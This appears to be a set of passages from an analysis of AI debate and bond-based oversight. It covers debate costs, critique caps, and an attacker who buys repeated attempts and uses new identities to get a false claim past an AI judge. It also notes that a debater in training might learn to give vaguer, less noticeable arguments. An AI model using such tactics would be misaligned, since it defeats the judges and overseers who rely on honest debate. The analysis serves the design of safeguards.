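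An AI debater in training also can't opt out when honest arguments become unprofitable. It would more likely learn to make shorter or vaguer arguments, which could be harder to notice than an honest participant leaving.

The developer pays for the computing in either case. Elasky and colleagues estimate that a debate cost between about 0.3 cents and $1.55, excluding the proposer's initial answer. In the three pairings where debate helped, stopping after the critic's first message gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time and cut these costs by 51% to 73%. So when one developer runs both debaters just to get a verdict, a cap of one critique is simpler than a price and seems to lose little. Longer debates may still be useful in training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, adding a rebuttal made it more reliable.

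If agents have different owners, a charge can be in real money, but it affects an agent's behaviour only if its owner responds. An owner who keeps losing bonds has a reason to retrain the agent, give it new instructions or withdraw it, but this may happen too late to stop the attack. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* describes a design in which an agent can keep acting while a claim against its owner's bond awaits settlement.

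### An attacker who needs only one success

Some attackers would pay a great deal to win once. Suppose a false claim is worth $1 million if the judge accepts it, and the judge accepts 5% of false claims. With a $30 bond, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average, losing 19 bonds and spending about $572 in total. The bond would have to exceed about $52,600 to make each attempt unprofitable on average, but an honest participant with $2 to gain could afford a bond of only $36.

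The square-root rule for blockchain bonds doesn't solve this, because it assumes that false claims always lose in the end. Here, the attacker can keep paying for new attempts until the judge makes a mistake.

Doubling the bond after each loss would make repeated attempts much more expensive. If the first bond were $30, the 19th loss alone would cost nearly $7.9 million. If the judge rejected 5% of true claims, with each error independent of the others, an honest participant would lose its first two bonds in only about one in 400 cases. But the attacker could keep the bond at $30 by using a new identity for each attempt.

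A cap of three attempts would leave the attacker with about a 14% chance of success, which is still high for a $1 million verdict. If a second judge with independent errors also had to accept the claim, the chance would fall to about 0.7%. The cap would have to cover all claims for the same false answer, whoever makes them.
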